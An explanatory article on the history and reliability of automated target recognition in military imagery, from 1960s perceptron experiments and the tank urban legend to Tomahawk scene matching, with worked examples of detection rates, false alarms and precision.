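# Automated image analysis for military intelligence and targeting: history and reliability

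## Finding targets in images by machine: the task and its measures

Automatic target recognition (ATR) is the use of software or hardware to find military objects, such as tanks, missile launchers and aircraft, in sensor data and to label what they are. Armed forces and intelligence agencies have worked on it since about 1960, first with aerial photographs and later with radar, heat-sensing cameras, satellites and drone video. It is usually meant to reduce the work of imagery analysts, who are trained to find and identify objects in aerial or satellite images (older documents call them photo-interpreters).

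The growing volume of imagery drives demand for automatic target recognition (ATR). The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite imagery for the US government, forecasts on its web page *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* that geospatial data could triple over five to ten years. Despite the name, most ATR has not been fully automatic. In *The Automatic Target-Recognition System in SAIP*, Novak, Owirka and colleagues (1997) described the methods of their day as a partnership in which algorithms search millions of pixels per image for candidate targets and analysts review the results.

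### Three kinds of image

An optical image records reflected light, as an ordinary photograph does. It needs daylight, and cloud or smoke will spoil it. A thermal infrared image records the heat that objects emit, so it works at night. A tank with a warm engine stands out against cold ground, but one that has stood idle for a day may not.

Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) sends out its own radio pulses and builds an image from the echoes it gathers along its path. It works in "nearly all weather and illumination conditions" (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition*), including at night and through cloud. Seasat-A, the first civilian satellite to carry SAR, was launched in 1978.

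SAR images do not look like photographs. A tank appears as a cluster of bright points where its edges and corners reflect the radar beam back, often beside a dark shadow, and a change in viewing angle can change which parts are bright. Grainy noise called speckle covers the whole scene, and tall objects appear to lean towards the sensor. Zhou and colleagues cite these effects as reasons why people find SAR images hard to read and why methods built for ordinary photographs do not always work on them.

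### Resolution, and how many pixels a tank fills

The simplest measure of detail is the ground sampling distance, the width of ground that one pixel covers. A tank hull of about 7 m by 3.5 m fills roughly 270 pixels (23 by 12) at 0.3 m per pixel, about 100 at 0.5 m, and about 25 at 1 m. E-International Relations' *What I Learned from Geolocating 1,000 Satellite Images* gives resolutions of 30 and 50 cm for images in Google Earth Pro, 10 m for the free Sentinel satellites, and 30 m for Landsat. At 10 m, the whole hull covers a quarter of one pixel.

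Processing can also discard detail. *GeoScope* (2026), a study of software that answers questions about very large overhead images, gives the example of a 4.5 m car, which spans 15 pixels at a resolution of 0.3 m per pixel. If the software shrinks a scene of 10,000 by 10,000 pixels to 2.5 million pixels in total so that the model can process it all at once, the car spans only about two pixels.

Pixel counts are only a rough guide to what a viewer can see in an image. *National imagery interpretability rating scales (NIIRS)* (1997) explains that the US NIIRS scale was developed because simple physical measures such as resolution failed to predict how useful an image would be. The scale runs from 0 to 9 and defines each level by tasks that an analyst can perform. The tasks in the table come from the *Civil NIIRS Reference Guide*, and the distances come from IEEE's *National Image Interpretability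 Rating Scales* (2022). These are ground resolved distances, the smallest separations at which two objects still appear as two.

| Level | Ground resolved distance | Optical | Thermal infrared | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.2–2.5 m | Identify tracked vehicles by general type, when in groups | Detect individual warm vehicles in garrison | Detect individual vehicles in a row at a known motor pool |
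| 5 | 0.75–1.2 m | Tell a vehicle-mounted radar from a trailer-mounted one | Detect armoured vehicles behind protective earth banks | Tell bridging equipment from medium or heavy armoured vehicles |
| 6 | 0.40–0.75 m | Identify the spare tyre on a medium-sized truck | Tell warm tanks from warm armoured personnel carriers | Tell small support vehicles from tanks |
| 7 | 0.20–0.40 m | Detect the anti-tank missile mount on an infantry fighting vehicle | Identify cars as sedans or station wagons | Tell a turreted, tracked personnel carrier from a medium tank |

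Radar lags well behind optical imagery here. An analyst can name a group of tracked vehicles by general type in a 2 m photograph, but needs radar several times finer to tell a tank from a personnel carrier. Several entries also depend on context, such as vehicles standing in a row, in garrison, or at a known motor pool. The scale rates what trained people can do, so it doesn't show how well software would do with the same pixels.

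### Detection, classification, identification

Detection establishes that an object is present. Classification establishes what kind of object it is, such as a tank, and identification establishes the exact model, such as a T-72. However, many engineers call classification "recognition", and Zhou and colleagues use "classification" for both kind and exact model.

Each level demands more detail than the one before. The Johnson criteria, an old rule of thumb, measure this detail by the number of pairs of light and dark lines ("cycles") a sensor can resolve across the target's smallest dimension. Leachtenauer gives a US Army version for vehicles: 1.0 cycle to detect a military vehicle, 4.0 to tell a tank from a personnel carrier or truck, and 6.4 to name the model. A cycle needs at least two pixels, so for a tank 3.5 m wide seen from above, pixels can be no larger than about 1.75 m, 0.44 m and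 0.27 m for these three tasks.

Those cycle counts give the observer only a 50% chance of success. A 90% chance requires between 1.75 and 3.6 times as many cycles, depending on which published version of the formula is used. The criteria also describe human observers and are inaccurate for many modern sensors, so they give only an order-of-magnitude estimate.

How specifically a system must identify an object depends on how the result will be used. Shelby Pierson, a former director for analysis at NGA, writes in *Sensing the Threat* that analysts often need to know only that an object is a tank or truck, whereas targeting may require telling a T-72 from a T-90, because the difference has operational, legal and escalation implications. She adds that the detailed labels this requires are hard to obtain and become outdated as adversaries modify their equipment. A commander about to strike also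 has to know whose vehicle it is, which even the exact type does not establish when both armies field it, as Russia and Ukraine do with the T-72.

The two customers' needs overlap, though. *NATO Target Reporting Categories*, from NCAP, a Scottish archive of aerial photographs, requires analysts to identify military vehicles by role and designation, since that can reveal the larger formation they belong to. For example, a tank's model may indicate its division.

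### What the output is for

Most ATR software screens images for analysts. It marks places worth a look, and a person decides what they are. Taylor (2025), in *AI-powered object detection technology to be provided to NGA by Maxar*, reported a typical arrangement in which the satellite company Maxar is under contract to deliver automated detections of aircraft, ships, ground vehicles and railcars to NGA within hours of taking the image. An analyst loses seconds or minutes checking a false detection. A missed target can do more harm, because an analyst who relies on the software may never look at that part of the image.

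The same output can go to a commander as a possible target. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), drawing on a book by the journalist Katrina Manson, describes such a case during the 2019 US raid in Syria on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Project Maven, the Pentagon's image-recognition programme, detected a vehicle that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Two men died. The survivor, who lost an arm, said they were farm labourers driving home, but the US military rejected his claim. The software may have been right that there was a vehicle, but detection could not establish who was in it.

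A recognition system can also guide a weapon by comparing images from its sensor with a stored description of the target. A person can catch an error only by watching the image after launch. NGA lists supplying the armed services with recognition models for "autonomous systems" among its objectives, a term that could include unarmed drones as well as weapons.

### The error measures and the threshold

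The *detection rate* is the share of real targets that the system finds. The *false alarm rate*, as used here, is the number of wrong detections per square kilometre searched. *Precision* is the share of the system's detections that are real targets. Most wrong detections come from *clutter*, which is everything in the scene that is not a target but can resemble one, such as rocks, trees, buildings and civilian vehicles.

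The technical literature also uses a different quantity with nearly the same name. *Target detection in synthetic aperture radar imagery* (2018), a survey, calls for a high probability of detection and a low *probability* of false alarm, which is the chance of a wrong answer on a single test. A detector may run one test per pixel. With 1 m pixels, a square kilometre contains a million of them, so a probability of one in a million produces about one false alarm per square kilometre.

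Detection rate and false alarm rate rise and fall together because the software scores each candidate on how much it resembles a target and reports those above a threshold. Lowering the threshold adds tanks that score badly because they stand under trees or show only a turret, but it also adds rocks and trucks with the same scores. Raising it removes both. For a given detector and set of images, the operator cannot improve one rate by changing the threshold without worsening the other. That requires a better detector or better images.

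*Performance of a High-Resolution Polarimetric SAR Automatic Target Recognition System* (Novak, Owirka and Netishen, 1993) describes a three-stage system from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. The first stage scanned the whole scene quickly, but it needed a low threshold to catch most of the targets and so produced a high density of false alarms. Two slower stages then examined only the candidates and cut that density by a factor of 100. Most later radar systems have kept some form of this design, but the later stages can only discard candidates, so they cannot recover a tank that the first scan misses.

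### One search, worked through

Suppose a search covers 1,000 square kilometres containing 40 tanks, and the detection rate is 80%. The system finds 32 tanks and misses 8. At 0.1 false alarms per square kilometre, it also produces 100 false detections, so 32 of its 132 detections are tanks and precision is 24%. At 10 per square kilometre, it produces 10,000 false detections, and precision falls to about 0.3%. If an analyst spends 30 seconds on each detection, the review takes a little over an hour in the first case and about 84 hours in the second.

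In general, with detection rate D, number of targets N, false alarm rate F and area A:

precision = (D × N) / (D × N + F × A)

Precision therefore depends on the density of targets on the ground, which is not a property of the software. The detection rate is 80% throughout the table.

| Area searched | Tanks present | False alarms per sq km | Tanks found | False detections | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
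| 1,000 sq km | 40 | 0.1 | 32 | 100 | 24% |
| 1,000 sq km | 40 | 10 | 32 | 10,000 | 0.3% |
| 10 sq km (a garrison) | 40 | 0.1 | 32 | 1 | 97% |
| 1,000 sq km | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 100 | 0% |

A demonstration over the garrison would impress anyone. The identical system sent to search open country would be wrong three times out of four.

Lowering the detector's threshold to find more of the tanks it missed can add many false alarms. If the change raises the detection rate to 90% and the false alarm rate from 0.1 to 1 per square kilometre, the search finds 4 more tanks but produces 900 more false detections, or 225 for each extra tank. That may be acceptable for an analyst hunting mobile missile launchers, but it could hardly be acceptable for a weapon.

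A single "accuracy" figure hides all of this. If the same 1,000 square kilometres are divided into squares 100 m on a side, a program that labels every square as having no tank is right on at least 99,960 of the 100,000 squares. Its accuracy is at least 99.96%, but it has found no tanks. Accuracy also misleads when it is measured on ready-cut images. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (2026) describes a radar collection in which every image is 128 pixels square and contains exactly one vehicle. A score on such images can show how well software tells vehicles apart, but not how often it raises false alarms on empty ground, because the test includes none. Lawfare reports that Maven's early detections were wrong more than half the time. That figure measures precision, and a false alarm rate cannot be calculated from it without knowing the area searched.

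Measuring a false-alarm rate also requires a large enough area of clutter. The Lincoln Laboratory trial of 1993 used 339 targets, enough to estimate a detection rate, but only 5 square kilometres of clutter. At 0.1 false alarms per square kilometre, that area would yield half a false alarm on average. Even if a test of that size produced no false alarms, the true rate could still be as high as 0.6 per square kilometre at the usual 95% confidence, which would mean 600 false detections in the search above.

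A system's rates hold for the "operating conditions" in which they were measured, such as the terrain, weather, viewing angle and target state, and may differ with another sensor or season. Novak, Halversen and colleagues (1995), in *Effects of Polarization and Resolution*, complained that organisations typically tested their own algorithms on a single data set from one radar, which made direct comparison difficult.

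### Confidence scores and calibration

Many systems attach a confidence to each detection, such as "tank, 90%". *Calibration* is the agreement between that stated confidence and how often the system is right. In a well-calibrated system, about 90 of every 100 detections marked "tank, 90%" should be tanks.

A well-calibrated system can still be bad at its task. In the 1,000 square kilometre search at the lower false alarm rate, a system that gave each of the 132 detections a 24% probability of being a tank would be almost perfectly calibrated, but it would not help the analyst choose which to check first. Calibration also does not reliably carry over from one area to another. A system tuned over the garrison, where 97% of its detections are tanks, would still report probabilities near 97% in open country, where only 24% are tanks, unless someone adjusted it for the rarity of tanks there.

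The user also has to know how to use a confidence score. Pierson finds that US intelligence has little doctrine for handling these scores or uncertainty, and says that organisations without such doctrine fall back on checking images by hand.

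## The perceptron and the first tank detectors, 1956–1969

American intelligence began looking for machines that could interpret photographs because it had more film than its analysts could examine. In July 1956 the CIA started flying the U-2, a high-altitude spy plane, over the Soviet Union, and Arthur Lundahl's analysts studied the results. His group became the National Photographic Interpretation Center (NPIC) in January 1961. *Undercover Algorithm* (O'Connor, 2023) reconstructs its early work on automation from declassified papers. The analysts worked around the clock after each of the 28 flights over Soviet territory, and Lundahl later estimated that his staff had worked 200,000 hours of overtime in one building alone, equal to roughly a hundred years of full-time work.

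The CORONA photographic satellites added to the workload. The first successful mission, in August 1960, covered more Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights together, though in much less detail. On 5 October, Lundahl wrote to the CIA's deputy director for intelligence proposing research on machines that could tell man-made from natural features and find specific shapes in photographs. He moved part of his 1961 budget to pay for the research.

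After the Cuban Missile Crisis began in October 1962, Navy and Air Force jets flew 168 low-level missions over Cuba in under 25 days, mostly over sites the analysts already knew. John Cain, who ran research and development at NPIC, probably had these flights in mind when he signed NPIC's *National Photographic Interpretation Center Technical Development Program June 1963* (1963). It criticizes the use of highly trained people for first scans of "negatively significant or highly redundant" photographs. O'Connor, a former imagery officer, takes "negatively significant" to mean that nothing at the site had changed since the last look. Cain wanted machines to dismiss such pictures. The tentative first goal was a system that would scan film quickly and pick out the photographs of probable intelligence value.

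NPIC was also paying for the Change Detector, which lined up two photographs of the same area, taken at different times, and displayed the differences without recognising anything in them. A laboratory model worked, but it resolved only 24 line pairs per millimetre, while NPIC was expecting film that recorded about 200 lines per millimetre. For recognition, Cain's staff looked to what they called "biological computers", above all the perceptron.

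### How a perceptron learned

The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt, of the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo, announced the perceptron in 1958. Rosenblatt (1958) promised a machine that would identify its surroundings "without any human training or control". The machine that the laboratory built, the Mark I Perceptron, did need training. An operator showed it examples that he had already identified, and its settings changed when it answered wrongly. It had three layers:

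- **Sensors.** A grid of 20 by 20 light-sensitive cells, 400 in all, received the image. Each cell was either on or off.
- **Association units.** Each unit had wires from a scattered, partly random set of sensors. It counted how many of them were on, and switched itself on if the count passed a threshold.
- **Response unit.** This multiplied the output of each association unit by an adjustable weight and added up the products. The sign of the sum was the answer.

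Adjustable resistors called potentiometers held the weights. O'Connor counts 512 of them. He also writes that the sensors registered shades of grey, but the engineer who ran the photo-interpretation tests reported that they did not.

Learning changed only the weights. The CIA's *Report on Perceptron and Conflex Concerning Automated Image Recognition* (1963) includes a paper model, dated 25 June 1962, that a reader could work by hand. It has ten association units and eight images, four of the letter P and four of the letter E, each in a different position. A positive sum means P and a negative sum means E. All the weights start at zero, and the response unit adds a constant 10 to every sum.

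The first P turns on units 5, 7 and 8. Their weights are zero, so the sum is 10, which is positive and therefore correct, and nothing changes. The first E turns on units 2, 5 and 6. The sum is again 10, but this time it should be negative. The rule is to push the sum as far below zero as it stood above, and to share the change equally among the weights of the active units. Going from +10 to −10 takes a change of −20, and a third of that, rounded, is −7. The three weights drop from 0 to −7, and the sum becomes 10 − 21 = −11. In general, if a wrong sum is S and N units are active:

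change in each active weight = −2S / N

The second P then undoes part of this correction, because it also turns on units 5 and 6.

| Image | Active units | Sum before | Change per weight | Sum after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First P | 5, 7, 8 | +10 | none | +10 |
| First E | 2, 5, 6 | +10 | −7 | −11 |
| Second P | 1, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 | −4 | +1 | +3 |

After more than twenty corrections the model classified all eight images correctly, although one P had a final sum of only 1 and one E had −1. The weights had been set using the same eight images, so the result showed only that the model could classify images it had already seen. The rule also works the same way whatever makes a unit active, so if every P in the training set had a smudge in the corner, the weights could come to depend on the smudge.

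### Murray's experiments

Albert Murray's *Perceptron Applications in Photo Interpretation* (1961) reported the first tests of the Mark I on anything resembling reconnaissance imagery. The Office of Naval Research paid for the tests. Murray trained the machine to respond to one shape, then showed it that shape and others in various positions. His "false alarm rate" is the share of non-target images that drew a response, not the number of false alarms per square kilometre.

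| Target | Targets detected | Non-targets that drew a response |
|---|---|---|
| Letter X, among nine other letters | 10 of 10 | 53 of 90 (59%) |
| X-shaped cross, among other shapes and patterns | 78 of 78 | 33 of 200 (17%) |
| Circle, among other shapes and patterns | 79 of 79 | 57 of 199 (29%) |
| Ship against a background of lines or dots | 20 of 24 (83%) | 3 of 24 (12.5%) |
| Aircraft inside a revetment | 11 of 12 (92%) | 2 of 36 (6%) |

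The letter test gave the oddest results. The machine mistook every E and every O for an X, but only one K in ten, although a K looks far more like an X to a person. The machine was therefore not recognizing X's by their crossed strokes. The circle test went more as expected, with squares causing the most confusion.

Murray tried two remedies. First, he projected each image in four related positions and combined the four answers. For the cross, this cut false responses from 27% to 3% without losing any targets. For the circle, it cut them from 47% to 33%, but the detection rate fell from 100% to about 70%. He also trained the machine not to respond to a sample of non-targets. Together, the two methods eliminated the cross detector's false responses to single shapes. However, when the cross shared the view with another shape, the detection rate was only 60%, compared with 97% without the extra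 training. Murray expected more rounds of training to recover most of the loss.

Murray showed the machine silhouettes, which he made by tracing objects from aerial photographs and filling in the outlines. He always projected them the right way up. He did not use the photographs themselves because the machine had only 400 cells and no greys, and would have turned them into what he called an "unintelligible hodgepodge of black spots". The "sea clutter" used with the ship was a slide of random lines or dots. There were also few trials, and 20 detections in 24 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 63% to 95%.

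The revetment test was small but well designed. A revetment is a protective wall around a parked aircraft, and Murray wanted the machine to respond only when an aircraft was inside one, so he also tested revetments and aircraft separately. The machine responded to none of 12 empty revetments and to 2 of 12 aircraft without revetments, so neither part alone was enough to explain the 11 correct responses. Few of the later tests in this period included such a check.

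His last experiment used a regular grid of dots, like the storage tanks at an oil depot. The machine found the full grid in at least 90% of trials when the image was 0.8 to 1.2 times its training size, but in only 40% at 0.6 times that size. Random lines behind the grid cut the rate to 20% even at the training size.

### Why the image had to be standardised first

The grid test exposed a basic weakness. Each weight belongs to a fixed set of sensors, so when an object moves, turns or changes size, it activates different sensors, and the machine then applies different weights. The operator can train the machine on every variation, but with 100 positions, 36 angles and 5 sizes, a single silhouette has 18,000 versions. In 1963, NPIC identified this as the common limitation of all the "biological computers" and reported that most development work had shifted to "prenormalization", which brings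 each image to a standard scale and orientation before recognition.

Cornell's researchers described their own solution in a paper that NPIC kept in its perceptron file. They proposed to leave the perceptron only the last part of the job:

1. A scanner samples the photograph every fiftieth of an inch and records each point as one of 16 grey levels.
2. A filter looks for points that stand out from their surroundings. Around each point of brightness A it draws a square frame, and computes the mean m and standard deviation σ of the brightness along the frame. It marks the point as part of an object if A differs from m by at least 1 grey level and at least 2σ.
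3. A program separates the marked points into individual silhouettes.
4. Another program centres each silhouette, turns its long axis upright and enlarges or shrinks it to a standard size.
5. A perceptron or similar device identifies the silhouette from a weighted sum.
6. A final stage combines the results, so that aircraft near a runway and a group of buildings make an airfield.

The researchers ran steps 1 to 4 on an IBM 704 computer. The results depended heavily on the size of the frame. On one photograph, a frame 8 points wide broke the buildings into pieces, one of 16 points reproduced them well, and one of 32 merged them. Only the largest frame found a seaplane ramp. Standardising also created errors. In one case the program enlarged a small clump of stray points until it looked like a building, and only a record of the clump's original size could have ruled it out. The researchers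 considered detection by far the hardest part, and called the situation almost hopeless where objects touched, were joined by a shadow or had only vague outlines.

The scores the laboratory presented in Washington on 20 December 1962 should be read with that in mind. The recogniser correctly classified 444 of 450 silhouettes (98.7%) and wrongly accepted 8 of 270 other shapes (3%). It made no mistakes on 240 aircraft of four types, including the Soviet Tu-104 and Il-18 airliners. It got 59 of 60 "tanks" right, but these may have been storage tanks, which Cornell's paper lists with aircraft, buildings and runways as typical objects.

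Cornell made all of these silhouettes synthetically to resemble what steps 1 to 4 should produce, so the test measured step 5 as if the earlier steps had worked. If those steps had delivered a clean silhouette for half of the objects, the complete system would have found about 49% of them. Cornell's researchers cautioned in the accompanying paper that they had too little data on synthetic patterns to state the system's capability with any reasonable confidence.

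### NPIC's interest, and when it began

Historians disagree about when the CIA became involved with the perceptron. Irwin (2024), in *Artificial Worlds and Perceptronic Objects*, places the agency's perceptron tests alongside its photo-interpretation in the lead-up to the Cuban Missile Crisis, which would date them before October 1962. O'Connor dates the CIA's involvement from March 1963, when Lundahl asked Cain in a handwritten note whether they wanted to support the perceptron. The documents support O'Connor's date. The Navy had paid for Murray's experiments, and the CIA memo of 2 April 1963 explains the perceptron from the beginning, as a device on which the staff had just been briefed.

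The date of the perceptron report is less clear. The CIA's catalogue gives 2 April 1963, but that is the date of the covering memo. Irwin credits one of the report's slides to a report of July 1963, and O'Connor lists a Cornell summary of August 1963 among the contents. Someone probably added papers to the file after April.

The memo records two briefings. The perceptron team presented its work on 19 March, and on 22 March another firm presented Conflex I, a "conditioned reflex computer" built on similar principles. NPIC's staff judged the perceptron work thorough but likely to be slow to produce usable equipment, and thought that a younger, more energetic group like the one behind Conflex might deliver the first practical target recogniser. The Navy could no longer fund the perceptron work and planned to stop in June.

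NPIC remained interested for almost three years. In January 1966 it awarded a new contract for automatic target recognition, the first that excluded the perceptron. O'Connor quotes the contract's justification, which lists four promising systems: the Army's Tactical Target Recognizer, the Natural Image Computer of the Army's mapping research agency, an Air Force device from the Rome Air Development Center, and Minos II, which the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) had built for the Army at Fort Monmouth. According to the justification, all four had "serious deficiencies" when measured against operational requirements.

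The quoted passage does not explain why the perceptron was missing. O'Connor points to slow computers, scarce training images and limited storage, but these problems affected the other systems too. The loss of Navy money and the unsolved problem of standardising images are at least as likely explanations. NPIC dropped the machine but not the idea. SRI's *Graphical Data Processing Research Study and Experimental Investigation* describes a small recogniser, apparently of the same family as Minos II, with an 8-by-8 grid of sensors and magnetic cores to store its settings. Its builders planned to start with "perceptron type logic".

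### A test on real photographs of tanks

*Final Technical Report Analysis of Prenormalization Techniques for Imagery Screening*, a contractor's report of 29 April 1966 released from the CIA's files, shows these deficiencies much more clearly. It describes a different way to remove the effects of position and angle. The contractor, whose name the censor removed, passed a narrow slit across the photograph and recorded the total light coming through it. Moving an object changed when its signal appeared, but not the signal's shape. To handle rotation, the contractor used slits at many angles, so that turning the object changed only the order in which the signals arrived. Filters then measured the shape of each signal regardless of its timing, and a learning program adjusted weights on those measurements much as a perceptron would. The team had meant to use Conflex I for the learning, but its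 memory disc failed, so they simulated it on general-purpose computers.

In one experiment the team trained the system to tell tanks from terrain and other man-made objects, then tested it on photographs not used in training. It correctly classified 88.9% of the tank pictures and 61.4% of the background pictures, and the team reported an overall score of 84.3%. These figures imply that about five in six of the test pictures contained tanks, so a system that labelled every picture "tank" would have scored about 83%.

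On real film, tanks would be rare. Suppose that 100 frames in 10,000 contain tanks and that the same rates hold. The system would pass 89 of the 100 to an analyst, along with about 3,820 of the 9,900 empty frames. The analyst could skip about 61% of the film, which would help an organisation with heavy overtime, but would never see 11 of the frames with tanks. Only about one in 44 of the frames passed on would contain any.

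A larger set of experiments, using a second type of filter, covered many kinds of target. The system missed 109 of 471 targets (23.1%) and wrongly classified 150 of 408 background pictures (36.8%) as targets. These figures overstate its accuracy, because most of the experiments tested it on shifted or turned versions of the pictures used to train it. In some comparisons between two types of target, the system heavily favored one type. It correctly identified 96.7% of orchards but only 16.7% of runways when distinguishing between the two, so it was classifying nearly everything as an orchard.

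The contractor's main claim was narrower, that errors did not depend on the picture's orientation. The evidence supports this reasonably well. The system recognised 43 to 45 of 50 to 52 tank pictures at each of four angles a quarter-turn apart, and a chi-square test showed no significant difference between them. The system had solved much of the orientation problem that had troubled the perceptron, but it still could not separate tanks from background well enough to be trusted alone.

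The test pictures were also easier than ordinary reconnaissance film, because the team chose targets that had clear outlines and filled about a tenth of the frame. They wrote that each company seemed to choose photographs that suited its own device, "since good results promote any program". They asked for a shared library with several hundred examples of each type of target, photographed in different seasons and surroundings. They also suspected "over-training", because they had kept adjusting the weights until the system made no errors on its training pictures, including the poor ones.

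### The limits of a single layer

In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT published *Perceptrons*, a mathematical study of what such machines could compute. According to O'Connor, the book stopped most research and government funding for many years. It came too late to have influenced NPIC's decision, but it identified a limit that training could not remove.

For example, suppose the machine should respond only when exactly one of two association units is on. Call the weights a and b, and the constant c. With neither unit on, the sum is c, which must be negative. With one on, the sum is a + c or b + c, and both must be positive. Adding these gives a + b + 2c > 0, so a + b + c > −c, which is positive because c is negative. The machine therefore also responds when both units are on, which it should not do.

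A second level of decisions solves this example. One unit can detect whether at least one input is on, another can detect whether both are, and the output can subtract the second answer from the first. Suitable weights for the lower level are hard to find, because an error in the final answer does not directly show which earlier decision caused it. Philco, an electronics company working for the US Army, had already designed a two-level tank detector by setting each level statistically.

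### Philco's tank detector

Harley and Bryan (1963), in *Semi-Automatic Imagery Screening Research Study and Experimental Investigation*, reported to the Army Signal Corps on work done between September 1962 and February 1963. Copies are sometimes dated 1962, but the cover date is 29 March 1963. The aim closely matched Cain's. The report defines screening as "gross selection, early in the total interpretation process" of areas that deserve a person's attention. The process was semi-automatic because a human would still do the interpreting.

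Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall, also of Philco, described the tank detector in *Recognition System Design by Statistical Analysis* (1964). Its first level made separate decisions about small parts of the picture, and its second combined them to decide whether a tank was present. The designers used statistics from sample photographs with and without tanks, whereas Rosenblatt's rule corrected one mistake at a time. In this kind of design, a feature gets a large weight if its average differs clearly between the two sets and it varies little within each.

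A perceptron trained to separate photographs with tanks from photographs without them can learn the features of a tank, but it can learn any other difference between the two sets equally well. If all the tank pictures come from one flight and all the empty ones from another, the film, light and season may distinguish the sets more consistently than the tanks do.

### The network that learned the weather

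A famous story describes this failure. The best-known version is in *What Artificial Experts Can and Can't Do* (1992), by the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an engineer. They wrote that in the early days of the perceptron, the US Army trained a network to recognise tanks partly hidden among trees. The network did well, even on photographs held back from training, but it failed completely on new photographs taken in the same woods. Eventually someone noticed that the original pictures with tanks were taken on a sunny day and those without on a cloudy day, so the network had learned to tell woods with shadows from woods without them.

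The Dreyfus brothers called the tank story a legend and named no project, report or researcher. The computer scientist Edward Fredkin later claimed to be its source. About half a century after the event, he recalled a meeting in Los Angeles where a speaker showed how a random network could learn to detect tanks in a picture of a field. Fredkin stood up and said that the picture with tanks was obviously taken in sunshine and the one without under cloud, so the network might only have learned to tell a bright picture from a dim one. His account includes no field trial, no embarrassment for the army and no later discovery of the flaw.

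Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer, collected many versions of the story in his essay *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*. He concluded that the event probably never happened, because there is no contemporary record of it and the details shift between tellings. Minsky and others have given their own versions, in which the tanks' nationality varies and the failure is blamed on the weather, the time of day or the film. Fredkin's recollection explains this well, since a sharp question could easily have become a story about a disaster as people repeated it.

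The missing record is the weaker part of the argument, because much of this work, including Philco's report, was secret or had restricted circulation. NPIC's perceptron programme went unpublished for more than half a century, until O'Connor found it, and a failed Army test could have vanished in the same way. Fredkin's memory is also uncorroborated. Philco's detector is a plausible subject for the talk he described, but that identification is a guess. Still, anyone who tells the story as fact should be able to name the network, and nobody has. Most likely, someone did show a tank-detecting network in the early 1960s, and Fredkin or another listener saw how it might have succeeded without recognising the tanks, but nobody established that it had.

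The error itself is possible. Suppose that sunny photographs with tanks turn on about 250 of the Mark I's 400 sensors, and cloudy photographs without tanks turn on about 150. If we ignore the association units for simplicity, a machine that gives every sensor the same weight and sets the threshold at 200 will sort all the pictures correctly without using any information about shape. When it is shown tanks under cloud, its detection rate will drop from 100% to zero, and when it is shown empty woods in sunshine, it will report a tank in every picture.

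Brightness here is a *spurious cue*, a feature that accompanies the target in the training images but not in general. As in the story, testing on held-back photographs does not expose such a cue, because photographs from the same two days share the same weather and the machine can pass by using brightness alone. Exposing the cue requires pictures that contain either the target or the cue without the other, such as tanks under cloud and empty woods in sunshine. Murray had done this on a small scale with his empty revetments.

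Preprocessing an image can remove a cue, but only one the designer has thought of. Cornell's contrast filter compares each point with its surroundings, so a uniform increase in brightness would not change its output. In the Dreyfus version, however, the cue was shadows, which contrast with their surroundings as a tank does and would have passed through the filter.

The same mistake was possible in the tank experiments of 1966. *Analysis of Prenormalization Techniques* mentions that some of the target pictures included opaque film edges and other markings. A learning program could have used those edges to recognise the target pictures, and the contractor reported no test with the edges removed. Nobody can now tell whether this happened, but researchers have since measured how much networks rely on the background in radar images of military vehicles.

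## Scene matching and infrared target recognition, 1970–1991

After the tank experiments of 1966, designers still had no reliable way to choose what to measure in a picture. Martin Levine of McGill University addressed this problem in April 1970 at a conference on pattern recognition hosted by the Army's Night Vision Laboratory in Virginia. He wrote in the U.S. Army Research Office's *Proceedings of the 1970 Army Numerical Analysis Conference* (1971) that "we have no theory to guide us" and that designers had relied on trial and improvisation.

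American weapons engineers then took two approaches. The Navy's Tomahawk cruise missile compared camera images with a stored picture of a place that planners had chosen in advance, so it did not have to recognise objects. The Army and Air Force wanted software that could find vehicles in thermal infrared images without a stored picture of the area.

### How the Tomahawk matched a scene

A Tomahawk missile steers by inertial guidance, which calculates its position from its accelerations and turns. Small errors grow during the flight, so the missile needs position fixes. It can get them by comparing the height of the terrain with a stored elevation map, but its most precise method is the Digital Scene Matching Area Correlator (DSMAC), invented at a Navy centre in Indianapolis. *Digital Scene Matching Area Correlator (DSMAC)* (Carr and Sobek, 1980) is an early published description. *Image Processing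 for Tomahawk Scene Matching* (Irani and Christ, 1994), by two engineers who worked on DSMAC at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, is the fullest account.

DSMAC photographed the ground at chosen places along the route to correct the missile's position. It did not search for the target. The missile flew to coordinates loaded before launch, regardless of who was in the target building.

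Preparation began with a reconnaissance photograph, usually weeks or months old. Software converted it to a view from straight overhead, averaged neighbouring pixels into coarser cells, and made each cell white if it was brighter than the average around it or black if it was darker. In flight, a video camera took a series of short exposures, and the missile's electronics reduced each one to black and white cells in the same way.

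This removed differences in overall brightness and contrast between the two cameras. It also reduced computation, because the work of matching rises with the fourth power of the resolution, so halving the resolution cuts the work by a factor of 16. The lost detail mattered little, because small features change over the months between the two pictures. Irani and Christ found that the pattern across the whole frame helped a match and that small features rarely did.

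The electronics then slid the frame over the reference picture and calculated the share of cells that agreed at every possible position. The highest score marked the likely position, but a wrong position could score highest by chance. For example, suppose a frame has 100 independent cells and the reference offers 5,000 positions. Unrelated patterns agree on 50% of their cells on average, with a standard deviation here of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100), or 5 percentage points. If the true position scores 65%, about nine wrong positions will score at least as well.

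The Block II version dealt with this by voting. It took three frames in a row and compared the distances between their best-match positions with the distance the missile had moved, according to its inertial data. Wrong matches scattered at random would seldom be the right distance apart. If at least two of the three positions were consistent, the missile used the one with the highest score. Otherwise it made no correction.

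Block IIA, which grew out of an idea Irani had in 1985, kept all the scores instead of only the best ones. It shifted each frame's scores to allow for the missile's movement and then added them, so that scores at the true position reinforced each other while chance variations averaged out. In the example above, averaging four frames halves the standard deviation to 2.5 points, which puts a 65% score six standard deviations above chance. Block IIA could therefore find the position from frames that individually showed no detectable match.

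Neither method removes an error that all the frames share. If the shadows have moved to the other side of the buildings since the reconnaissance photograph was taken, the best match is likely to move with them, and every frame can give the same wrong position.

### Season, shadow, snow and night

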